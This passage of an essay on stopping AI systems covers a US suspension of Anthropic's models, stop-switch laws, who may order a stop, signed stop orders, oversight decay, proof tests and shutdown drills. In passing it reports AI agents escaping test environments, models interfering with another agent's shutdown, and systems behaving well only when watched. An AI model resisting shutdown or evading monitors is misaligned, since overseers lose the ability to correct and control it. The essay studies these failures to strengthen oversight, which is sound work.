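Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, three days before the US government ordered its suspension. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, which Anthropic offered to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. In Fable 5, programs called *classifiers* detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and diverted them to a weaker model.

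The government's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. In it, the government cited national security and told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

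Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for all customers to be sure it complied with the order. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards as evidence, but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also said that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), the company suggests that the order came from a misunderstanding. Anthropic accepted that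 the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statute to set out a process based on technical facts.

It is hard to say who was right, because the government never published the directive. Officials may have good reason to keep the details of a security flaw secret, and waiting for harm would defeat the purpose of the order. But if other public models could do the same things, withdrawing these two gained little. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence a stop depends on. An evaluator with that right could have checked Anthropic's comparison with other models without making the flaw public.

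By 26 June the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. On 30 June it announced in a post, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

The government had no switch of its own, so the stop depended on Anthropic carrying out an order it disagreed with. The government's right to give the order was also unclear, because it never stated the legal basis. Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of US export controls in this way. The government therefore had effective authority but doubtful formal authority, much like the engineer who holds the credentials but has no mandate to use them. That month, OpenAI also complied under protest when the government asked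 it to delay GPT-5.6, although the government's leverage came only from voluntary agreements. A foreign developer, or one that had published its model's weights, might have been unable or unwilling to comply.

Stopping a model also may not stop the activity that uses it. If the purchasing workers had been running on Fable 5 when it was stopped, and their orchestrator had switched them to Opus 4.8, they would have kept buying bearings. The stop would still have addressed a government's concern about what Fable 5 could do, but it would not have helped a manager who wanted the orders to end.

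A stop requires stronger evidence when it cannot be limited to the users of concern. Under the rule given earlier, the threshold for stopping at once is C / (C + L), where L is the loss from waiting and C is the cost of a needless stop. Suppose L is 100, and C is 100 for cutting off everyone but 5 for cutting off only the users of concern. The threshold is then 50% for cutting off everyone and about 5% for the selective stop. The rule assumes that whoever decides counts the costs to everybody, but a government department may not, since it does not lose the customers.

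A developer has to build a way to identify the users an order covers before the order arrives. It can easily suspend one account, but to sort users by nationality it would have to collect proof of citizenship from all of them, and many would reasonably object.

### How often anyone stops an AI system

Perez's finding that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of AI incidents depends on how two language models classified the incidents. Working independently under a protocol he had fixed in advance, each model recorded what stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nobody did, whether anyone could have.

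Stops were more common for more autonomous systems, possibly because people can see when a car has hit something but may never learn that a biased score has harmed them.

Fixing the protocol in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting the questions to suit the answers, and using models from two laboratories makes the result depend less on the quirks of either model. But agreement between the models is only weak evidence that they are right. If each misjudges 20% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and about 6% of those shared answers are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question, and 20% of the answers are wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share some mistakes, and only a comparison with careful human readers could show how many.

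The count of stops is more reliable than the findings about whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing for each kind of harm. Journalists often report whether somebody switched a system off, but seldom who held which permissions, so a model that classifies the incident has to infer whether anyone could have stopped it.

### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed 40 rules and frameworks for AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. Korea's law on digital services, for example, provides for an emergency shutdown only when a government agency requests it. No leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

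Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14(4)(e) will require that the person overseeing such a system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The company that provides the system must build this in, and the company that uses it must arrange the oversight. Article 26(5) will also require the user company to suspend use when it has reason to think the system poses certain risks.

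The Act doesn't specify who may order the halt, what evidence or expertise they need, or what happens if the stop fails or was unjustified. A company could comply by giving the stop button to a junior employee who doesn't know when to press it. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and a system that buys bolts is unlikely to qualify.

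The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House on 23 July. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

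The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which the government would then check.

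The bill has several weaknesses:

- **It acts late.** The Secretary cannot issue an order on the ground that an incident is about to happen. Interference with a shutdown may come before any physical harm, which softens this problem without removing it.
- **It excludes structured testing.** The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, so OpenAI might have argued that the exclusion applied, at least until its agents left the test environment.
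- **The fines may be too small.** Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so it might prefer to pay. The Attorney General could also take it to court.
- **It does not say when an order ends.** The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, or go to court, but the bill sets no conditions for restarting the model.

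The bill would have little effect on the purchasing system. It might bind the model's developer, but the manufacturer sells no AI service, and €100,000 worth of bearings is far below the damage threshold. As of Perez's October survey, Congress had enacted no federal rules on stopping AI. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on its contracts, which should oblige the cloud providers and the supplier to act on a stop request within a few minutes at any hour.

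California has moved slowly towards a similar power. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. On 18 September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several test environments, he signed an executive order on the subject, giving officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order did not require anyone to install a "kill switch", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

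Their report proposes that the state be able to halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the imminent danger has passed, and investigate afterwards. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when companies refuse to act. Large developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models.

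These proposals would fill two gaps in the federal bill by allowing the state to act before harm occurs and requiring it to end the order. But a power reserved for companies that refuse would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were the attackers.

The report has no legal force, and California cannot yet order such a shutdown. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

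### When the stop itself does harm

People have worried about misuse of much simpler switches. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. London's transport authority relies on fines to deter people from stopping an escalator when there is no emergency.

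Wrongly stopping a widely used AI model can affect far more people than stopping an escalator as a prank, which endangers only the people on it. Someone who seized the model's switch could cut off every customer and demand money to restore the service. A government could use a lawful emergency power against a company that had displeased it, and keep its evidence secret. An honest official could also misjudge whether a stop is needed.

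Centralising the switch makes each mistake larger, even if mistakes are no more frequent. Suppose 10,000 factories each have their own switch, and somebody presses each switch by mistake once every ten years. About three factories stop on an average day, and their competitors can make up for the lost output. If all 10,000 share one switch, and somebody presses it by mistake once every ten years, each factory stops as often as before, but all the factories stop at the same time.

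Letting stop orders expire limits the damage they can do. Under the Clean Air Act's sixty-day limit, the regulator has to justify an order again or let it lapse. But if an emergency outlasts the order and somebody forgets to renew it, the system may restart, so an expiry date is safer for a regulator with a staff of lawyers than for a factory's night shift.

Appeals are another protection, but a company could use them to delay a necessary stop. Under both the federal bill and the Californian proposal, the order therefore takes effect before the appeal. Under the federal bill, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary has five days to answer. No answer counts as a refusal. A wrongful order could easily last a week before a court reviews it. A week's stop is tolerable for a system that buys bolts, but much less so for one that a hospital depends on.

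### One holder, any holder or all of them

Whether several people should have to agree on a stop depends on which does more harm, missing an emergency or stopping a healthy system. Suppose three people oversee the purchasing system. Each misses 20% of emergencies and wrongly decides to stop the system in 1% of ordinary weeks. If their mistakes are independent, the possible arrangements compare as follows.

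| Who can stop the system | Emergencies missed | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 20% | About one every two years |
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | About three every two years |
| Any two of the three together | 10% | About one every 65 years |
| Only all three together | 49% | About one every 19,000 years |

Requiring two of three people to agree on a stop leads to fewer wrongful stops and fewer missed emergencies than relying on one person. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates wrongful stops, but the system then keeps running in half of all emergencies.

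If there is one emergency a year and missing it costs €1 million, letting any one of the three stop the system is cheapest as long as a wrongful stop costs less than about €63,000. Above that, requiring two to agree is cheaper. Requiring all three is cheapest only if a wrongful stop costs more than about €25 million.

These figures ignore the time it takes to find a second person. With ten payments of €2,000 going out each minute, a ten-minute search costs €200,000. Including that cost raises the point at which two holders become cheaper from €63,000 to about €180,000. The three holders may also make the same mistakes, particularly if they all rely on one dashboard, in which case a second or third holder adds less than the table shows.

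The company can use different arrangements for different levels of interruption. A short pause does little harm, so any one of the three could order it. Deleting the workers' memory or cancelling a year's contracts is hard to undo, so either should require two of them.

Outside companies fit none of these arrangements, because each controls only part of the system. Suppose the manufacturer needs prompt help from four of them to stop everything, and each has an independent 90% chance of responding in time. All four respond in time in only about 66% of emergencies. This unplanned arrangement also lets any one company disrupt purchasing by mistakenly causing a partial stop. If each does so once in ten years, the manufacturer suffers a disruption about every two and a half years.

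Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each place where somebody can halt an AI system, and a public emergency power over the underlying infrastructure. This would reduce missed stops, but somebody may press any added switch wrongly, and he accepts that the law must weigh both dangers. For the manufacturer, the most useful extra switches would stop the whole activity, such as a second way to close all three gateways. Another switch that halts only the workers on one cloud would add most of the same risk while doing little to prevent missed stops.

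### How to tell that an order is genuine

Whoever receives a stop order needs to know who sent it and whether that person may give it. A display name is poor evidence of either, as the agent that obeyed a stranger showed. A digital signature is much better, and in the purchasing system it could work like this:

1. Everyone entitled to stop something has a secret key on a personal device. The gateway has a matching public key for each of them and a list of what each may stop.
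2. The manager's device writes an order that states the system, the action, the time and a serial number, and signs it with her key.
3. The gateway uses her public key to check that her secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the order since. It then checks the list to see whether she may give this order.
4. It rejects any order that is out of date or repeats a serial number, because a thief could otherwise record a genuine order and send it again next month.
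5. It carries out the order and returns a signed confirmation.

The signature proves only that somebody used the manager's key, so a thief who has stolen the key can give orders in her name. The company needs a quick way to cancel a key, and at least one other person with their own key in case the manager loses hers.

Strict checks can also block a stop that the company needs. If the manager's phone is dead at one in the morning, the gateway will reject her order and accept the workers' payments. The company could put a physical button for a short pause in the control room, where access to the room is proof enough. Restarting the workers could still require two signatures, since a forged restart during an emergency is usually more dangerous than a forged pause.

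Companies need a way to verify orders from governments too. The letter to Anthropic was genuine, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg, but it arrived late on a Friday and demanded fast action, as many fraudulent messages do. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to confirm that they have obeyed an order, but it includes no procedure for confirming that the order is real. A telephone number agreed in advance, which companies could call to check an order, would help a lot.

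### Agents that nobody is meant to stop

Some developers deliberately give up the power to stop their agents. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed experts, founders and developers who work on *decentralised AI agents*. Such an agent can have its own cryptocurrency wallet and social media accounts. Its program may run in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Smart contracts*, programs run by a blockchain's network of computers, can enforce the rules for its money. If the sealed program creates the wallet's key and never reveals it, no person can spend the agent's money or take it back.

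These designs appeal because people can deal with the agent without trusting whoever launched it. A founder who can change an agent's program may also be able to empty its wallet, and investors have lost a lot of money to founders who did. But language models are still unreliable, and Hu and colleagues identify a tension between removing the need for trust and giving autonomy to a program that makes things up. Tamper resistance normally keeps an agent from disabling a stop, but in these designs it keeps anyone from correcting the agent, even when it makes mistakes.

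Agents designed to run outside their deployer's control are probably easier to interrupt than their designers intend, because other parties can still stop them. If the agent runs on a rented model, the developer can cut off access. A social media company can suspend the agent's account, and the owner of the machine it runs on can unplug it. A state can order any of these companies to act. For none of them to be able to stop it, the agent would need a model with published weights, machines in several countries whose owners would take over from one another, and tasks that don't depend on any ordinary company.

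Even a successful stop may leave the money out of reach. If the machine's owner unplugs it and the only copy of the key is lost, the wallet stays on the blockchain and nobody can use its money to repay the people the agent has harmed. Whoever launches such an agent could prevent this by writing a stop into the smart contract. For example, the contract could freeze the wallet and return the remaining money if two thirds of the contributors vote for it, or stop releasing funds after each month unless the contributors renew their consent. The stop has to be written before the launch, because afterwards there may be nobody who can add it.

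## How authority decays unnoticed and how to test it

Suppose the manufacturer tests its stop on the day the purchasing system starts work. The manager gives the order, all three gateways close and the buying stops. Two years later she still has the right to give that order, and her button still closes the same three gateways. But by then, with no sign of it on her screen, the workers may have found other ways to buy, and the company may have nobody else left who can do the buying.

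### How a working stop wears out

Any new connection can open a route around the stop, as the saved login for a supplier's web shop did. If the company adds one connection a month, and each has a 3% chance of opening a route that nobody reviews, the chance of at least one such route after two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

Permissions pile up because people notice a missing permission much sooner than an unnecessary one. A worker that lacks a permission halts in the middle of a job and somebody complains within the hour, whereas an extra permission doesn't disrupt the work. If engineers grant four permissions a month and withdraw one, the workers hold 36 more after a year, and any of them might allow a worker to reopen a gateway. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems in general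 towards wider permissions and more critical work. They recommend the old security principle of *least privilege*, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. Somebody has to keep applying it because permissions tend to remain in place after the tasks that needed them have ended.

Human review can fade into routine approval. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term *fictional human oversight* in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* for arrangements in which a person signs off on decisions without the time, evidence or authority to judge them. People rely on a system more with each satisfactory result, and serious errors may be too rare to correct this reliance. Fatigue and poor treatment of staff make the problem worse. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) note in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that poor working conditions can erode an overseer's motivation and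 attention.

The approval rate is a poor guide to whether review still works. If 1% of orders are faulty, a buyer who catches every faulty order approves 99% of all orders, and so does a buyer who rejects one order in a hundred at random. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. If the company plants 20 faulty orders, the careful buyer rejects all 20, while the random one has an 82% chance of rejecting none.

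People also lose the skill to do the work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at those centres may explain the drop, but one of that size within months is worrying. A buyer who has not negotiated with a steel supplier for two years has probably lost some skill too.

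This decay is more likely after years without accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes how organisations relax safeguards after such a period because they mistake luck for proof that the safeguards were never needed. If a serious fault occurs once in five years on average, a company has a 67% chance of getting through two years without one, whether or not it could still stop its AI system.

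Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and *management of change*, which means checking how each change would affect the safeguards before making it. At the manufacturer, an engineer who wants to connect a new tool would first add it to the drawing of routes and show that the company can still cut every route.

### When stopping costs more than the harm

Dependence can take away the use of a stop without touching its machinery. Let p be the probability that a fault is real, H the harm it would do if the system kept running, and C the cost of halting. A controller who weighs only these costs lets the system run as long as

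p × H < C

The earlier rule for acting on an uncertain alarm counted the losses from a halt only when the alarm was false. A company that depends on its system suffers those losses even when the alarm is true.

Suppose a fault would cost the manufacturer €500,000 if the system ran for another day. In the first year, human buyers can take over by working some overtime. By the third year they have all left, so halting the system idles the factory.

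| Year | Who can buy parts by hand | Cost of a day's halt | Chance of a real fault above which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Six buyers | €5,000 | 1% |
| Second | Two buyers | €40,000 | 8% |
| Third | Nobody | €400,000 | 80% |

If the manager estimates a 20% chance that the fault is real, the expected harm is €100,000. She stops the system in the first two years but lets it run in the third, although neither the fault nor the button has changed.

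Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep both its legal authority and its physical access and still find it hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. In such a case, the manager still has effective authority under the working definition, because the activity would end if she decided to end it, but that authority has become useless to anyone relying on her to do so.

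She may well be right not to stop the system in the third year. A hospital that can no longer dispense drugs without its software should think hard before switching it off. The company made its mistake earlier, when it let its last two buyers go and counted their salaries as a saving without counting the loss of its ability to buy without the system.

The comparison also leaves out harm to other people. If four fifths of the €500,000 would fall on suppliers and customers, a manager who considers only her own company's share weighs €20,000 against the cost of the halt, so she lets the system run in the second year too. Barrett and colleagues add that powerful investors may resist a shutdown, and that executives who have staked their reputations on a project are slow to admit that it needs one.

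A *fallback*, another way to do the essential work, restores the option to stop by lowering C. Suppose the manufacturer had kept its last two buyers for a total of €120,000 a year. Stopping on a 20% suspicion would then cost €40,000, while carrying on would cost €100,000 on average. Keeping the buyers would therefore save an average of €60,000 per alarm, so two such alarms a year would cover their pay. In a year without alarms, the accounts would show the €120,000 expense but no savings.

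The fallback has to keep working despite whatever caused the halt. A second AI purchasing system built on the same model is no help if the fault is in the model or a government has suspended it. The second system also gives the company one more system to stop. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes a security executive who expects smaller companies to depend on the same few leading models. If one of those models went down, the companies using it would all be looking for substitutes in the same week, and freelance buyers would be expensive. The two buyers also have to place some real orders every month so that they remain able to take over.

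### Dependence beyond one company

Customers' attachment to an AI system can be enough to make it harder to stop. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model that some people treated as a companion, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company gave paying customers the old model back. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

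This was a product decision, not an emergency, and OpenAI clearly had the power to switch off the model. Still, complaints from disappointed customers were enough to undo the first retirement. By the second, users had had six months to get used to newer models, and the retirement held. The episode is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done if GPT-4o had been dangerous, but a company in that position would have to expect the same protests.

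Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over these roles, each replacement may be sensible, but institutions lose a reason to care what people want. Institutions that keep relying on people lose ground to competitors that don't. As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, the economy, culture and the state could all drift away from human preferences, leaving people unable to command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen without any AI system resisting a stop. Each replacement makes stopping the systems a little more disruptive, and it can become prohibitively disruptive without anyone deciding that it should.

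Noticing the loss of authority may not be enough to stop it. If everyone had an AI adviser that faithfully served them, the advisers could warn them and help them organise, but a company that knows it is becoming dependent may still see no way to hold back while its rivals press on. A serious objection is that people can keep influence without being needed for work, as pensioners do because they vote and own property. But pensioners live in states that still need everybody else's labour and taxes.

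Probably the most useful criticism comes from Sienicki and Sienicki, who argue that handing over decisions is not the same as permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to take decisions back, along with the institutions and alternatives they need to do so. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent has to explain how these would disappear. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, and it already operates on a small scale when a company sheds its purchasing staff. But the company can hire new staff within months, and there is no evidence yet that a society could not do something similar.

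### Four ways a stop order can fail

A company that wants to test its procedure for stopping an AI system needs a list of ways the stop could go wrong. Barrett and colleagues draw on *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method that safety engineers developed for aircraft, plants and similar systems. Analysts using STPA treat accidents as failures of control and examine how each order a controller might give could lead to harm. An order to stop could do so in four ways.

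| How the order fails | Example | What makes it likelier over time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June | Dependence, and a run of false alarms |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | An agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's name | The list of people who may order a stop goes out of date |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | Knight Capital's program traded for 45 minutes | The people who knew the right sequence leave |
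| It ends too soon | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day | More people are waiting for the system to come back |

The last failure is easy to miss because most tests end when the system halts. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration errors to be especially hard to avoid when an AI system acts much faster than the people in charge of it.

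STPA also catches accidents that checking each part separately would miss because every part works as designed. One example is the orchestrator replacing workers that an engineer has just killed.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method only to a simple invented example, an intelligence agency with human controllers and one controlled system. They left out interactions among several agents and do not claim that the method finds every hazard. The four failures are a starting point for a distributed system, where each party that can halt something needs its own list of failures.

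### Proof tests

A safety valve that sits idle for years may rust shut, and nobody will know until the pressure rises. Industrial engineers therefore run *proof tests*, in which they activate the safety device and repair it if it doesn't respond.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate λ per year and engineers test the device every T years. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is zero. By the next test, the chance has climbed to about λ × T. If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, the average chance that the device fails when needed is about half of that:

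λ × T / 2

With 0.1 failures a year, yearly tests give 5% and monthly tests about 0.4%.

A second device, or *channel*, helps less than people expect. Suppose the manufacturer can stop payments either by closing the gateway or by having the bank freeze the account. It tests both once a year, and a tenth of the failures disable both at once, perhaps because the manager uses the same login for each. These shared failures occur 0.01 times a year, so they add 0.01 / 2, or 0.5%, to the average chance that both channels are down. The channels can also fail separately. Each channel's chance of having failed that way rises to 0.09 over the year, so the chance that both have done so averages 0.09² / 3, or about 0.3%. The total is about 0.8%, mostly from shared failures.

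| Arrangement | Average chance that the stop fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 5% |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.4% |
| Two channels, tested yearly, a tenth of failures shared | 0.8% |
| Two channels, tested monthly, a tenth of failures shared | 0.04% |

On these figures, one channel tested monthly is safer than two tested yearly, and it is likely to be cheaper.

Tests also cost money. If each test costs €2,000 in interrupted work, a failed stop costs €500,000 and the company has one emergency a year, then tests and expected losses for one channel total about €27,000 a year with yearly tests, €14,000 with tests every three months and €26,000 with monthly tests.

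A test also has to use the live system. Suppose the engineers test by closing a copy of the payment gateway, and this cannot reveal a fifth of the possible failures, such as a wrong address in the live settings. Those failures keep accumulating at a rate of 0.02 a year, so after five years there is about a 10% chance that at least one is present, even if the company has passed every monthly test.

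### Why a passed test may mean little

The formula assumes that failures occur at random and at a steady rate, which is roughly true of failures caused by rust. A software stop is more likely to break when someone installs an upgrade, so a company that tests on the first of each month and upgrades on the second could have a broken stop for nearly a month before finding out. It should test after every significant change as well as on a regular schedule.

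Another assumption is that the device behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency. A language model, unlike a valve, can sometimes distinguish the two. Barrett and colleagues describe a system that behaves well whenever its controllers are checking and pursues other aims when detection is unlikely. Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is a 5% chance that its agents would resist a real stop, and that agents that would resist would still pass a drill 90% of the time. A passed drill then lowers its estimate only to about 4.5%. If such agents recognised every drill and therefore always passed, even a hundred passes would leave the estimate at 5%.

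The formula also treats emergencies and failures of the stop as unrelated. A stuck valve does not raise the pressure in a boiler, but an agent that finds an unreviewed route to the company's money may use that route both to cause an emergency and to get around the stop. The stop is then more likely to fail in an emergency than on an average day.

Ordinary tests can miss problems even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.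 This is encouraging, but replaying known failures is an easy test for a monitor built with those failures in mind.

The manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by taking the model out of the test. An engineer replaces it with a simple program that keeps sending small orders through every channel on the drawing, whatever it is told. The program can't recognise a test or pretend to obey, so if all of its orders fail after the stop, the gateways work without the agents' cooperation. The program tests only the channels on the drawing, so the manufacturer still needs people to look for any that are missing.

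A few passed drills cannot prove that a stop is highly reliable. To be 95% confident that it works at least 99% of the time, a company needs about 300 passes in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. At one drill a month, that takes 25 years. An automatic test every night could reach 300 passes in ten months, but it would cover only the gateways.

### What a drill should measure

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. It recommends that agents pass the drill before they get access to anything important, and that organisations test them as a team.

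Some evidence supports testing agents together. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 experiment by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, who gave 17 models the chance to interfere with another agent's shutdown. The models interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents and 8.4% of control runs. The setting was artificial, so the rates may not carry over to a real company, but a drill on one agent at a time could not have detected the behaviour.

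A drill at the manufacturer could begin with a harmless planted fault, such as a series of absurd orders to a supplier who knows about the drill. Timing would start before anyone notices the fault, so the result would include the time people take to detect it and decide. The last column gives invented results.

| What to measure | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | The bank's record of the last payment, not the agents' own reports | 19 minutes from the first absurd order, 7 of them after the manager's decision |
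| Activity remaining | Gateway logs, cloud bills, suppliers' confirmations | 48 jobs with the supplier's agent, and one worker missing from the inventory |
| Restarts | The same records a week later | Thursday's queued task started a new worker |
| Attempts to get round the stop | Refused requests, new accounts, messages asking staff to reopen a gateway | 212 refused payments and one blocked email asking a supplier to ship on credit |
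| Recovery without the system | Orders that people place by hand | 30 an hour instead of 240, enough for urgent parts |

The 212 refused payments are probably ordinary retries, since most software tries again when a request fails. The email deserves an investigation because it would have worked if the email gateway had stayed open, though it may be a worker's innocent attempt to get its bolts.

The company should then bring the system back as carefully as it would after a real emergency, and count duplicate payments and lost orders. It should also have the human buyers do the purchasing for a whole day, because a fallback that works for ten minutes may still fail by the afternoon. If it does, the manager will be as reluctant to stop the system as before.

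The company has to decide in advance what counts as success, or everyone who took part will think a halt of 19 minutes was fine. Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, reports similar advice from people who run emergency exercises, who recommend setting measures such as response time beforehand and adding realistic obstacles. For example, one consultant tells participants that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. For the manufacturer, the equivalent is to hold the drill at one in the morning without warning the engineer.

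### What developers and governments have published

Most exercises that organisations have made public are discussions. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran the federal government's first *tabletop exercise* on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours talking through an imagined attack involving an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, in which players responded to scenarios where advanced AI outpaced governance. OpenAI also holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through possible events, according to a spokesperson's statement reported in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

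Such exercises are good at revealing that two departments each expected the other to give the order, but they can't reveal that a gateway stays open. No developer or government appears to have published results from a drill in which it halted a working multi-agent system and measured what kept running.

OpenAI has come closest by publishing a figure for its own stop. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, a service that covers the models in its research work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains the procedure:

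1. Each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which it attaches to every request for model output.
2. The software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job still has permission before it answers.
3. When a person or a monitoring program orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as stopped and denies its later requests.
4. Output ends within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions for a short time in order to handle the volume of requests.

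If Control Room itself goes down, model output stops, which is the strict default. But the job's own code keeps running, so this stop has the same gaps as any other cut between an agent and its model. In the purchasing system, a 35-second delay during the bearings fault would let about six more payments go out.

Routine use continuously tests Control Room's ability to grant permission, because every request depends on it and researchers would complain at once if it failed. Its ability to refuse is used only when somebody stops a job, so that ability still needs proof tests. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and no independent check of it seems to be public.

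In September 2026, California Governor Newsom issued an order calling for ongoing independent checks of whether emergency shutdown mechanisms are effective, Financial Express reports. Ongoing checks are the right thing to ask for because these mechanisms can become less effective over time, but no results seem to be public yet.

A useful verifier would need to run its own test program, read the bank's records and see whether the human buyers can cope, because the company's written procedure mostly shows who has the right to order a stop. It should also choose the test date and keep it secret, since a company that knows the date can have its best engineer ready.
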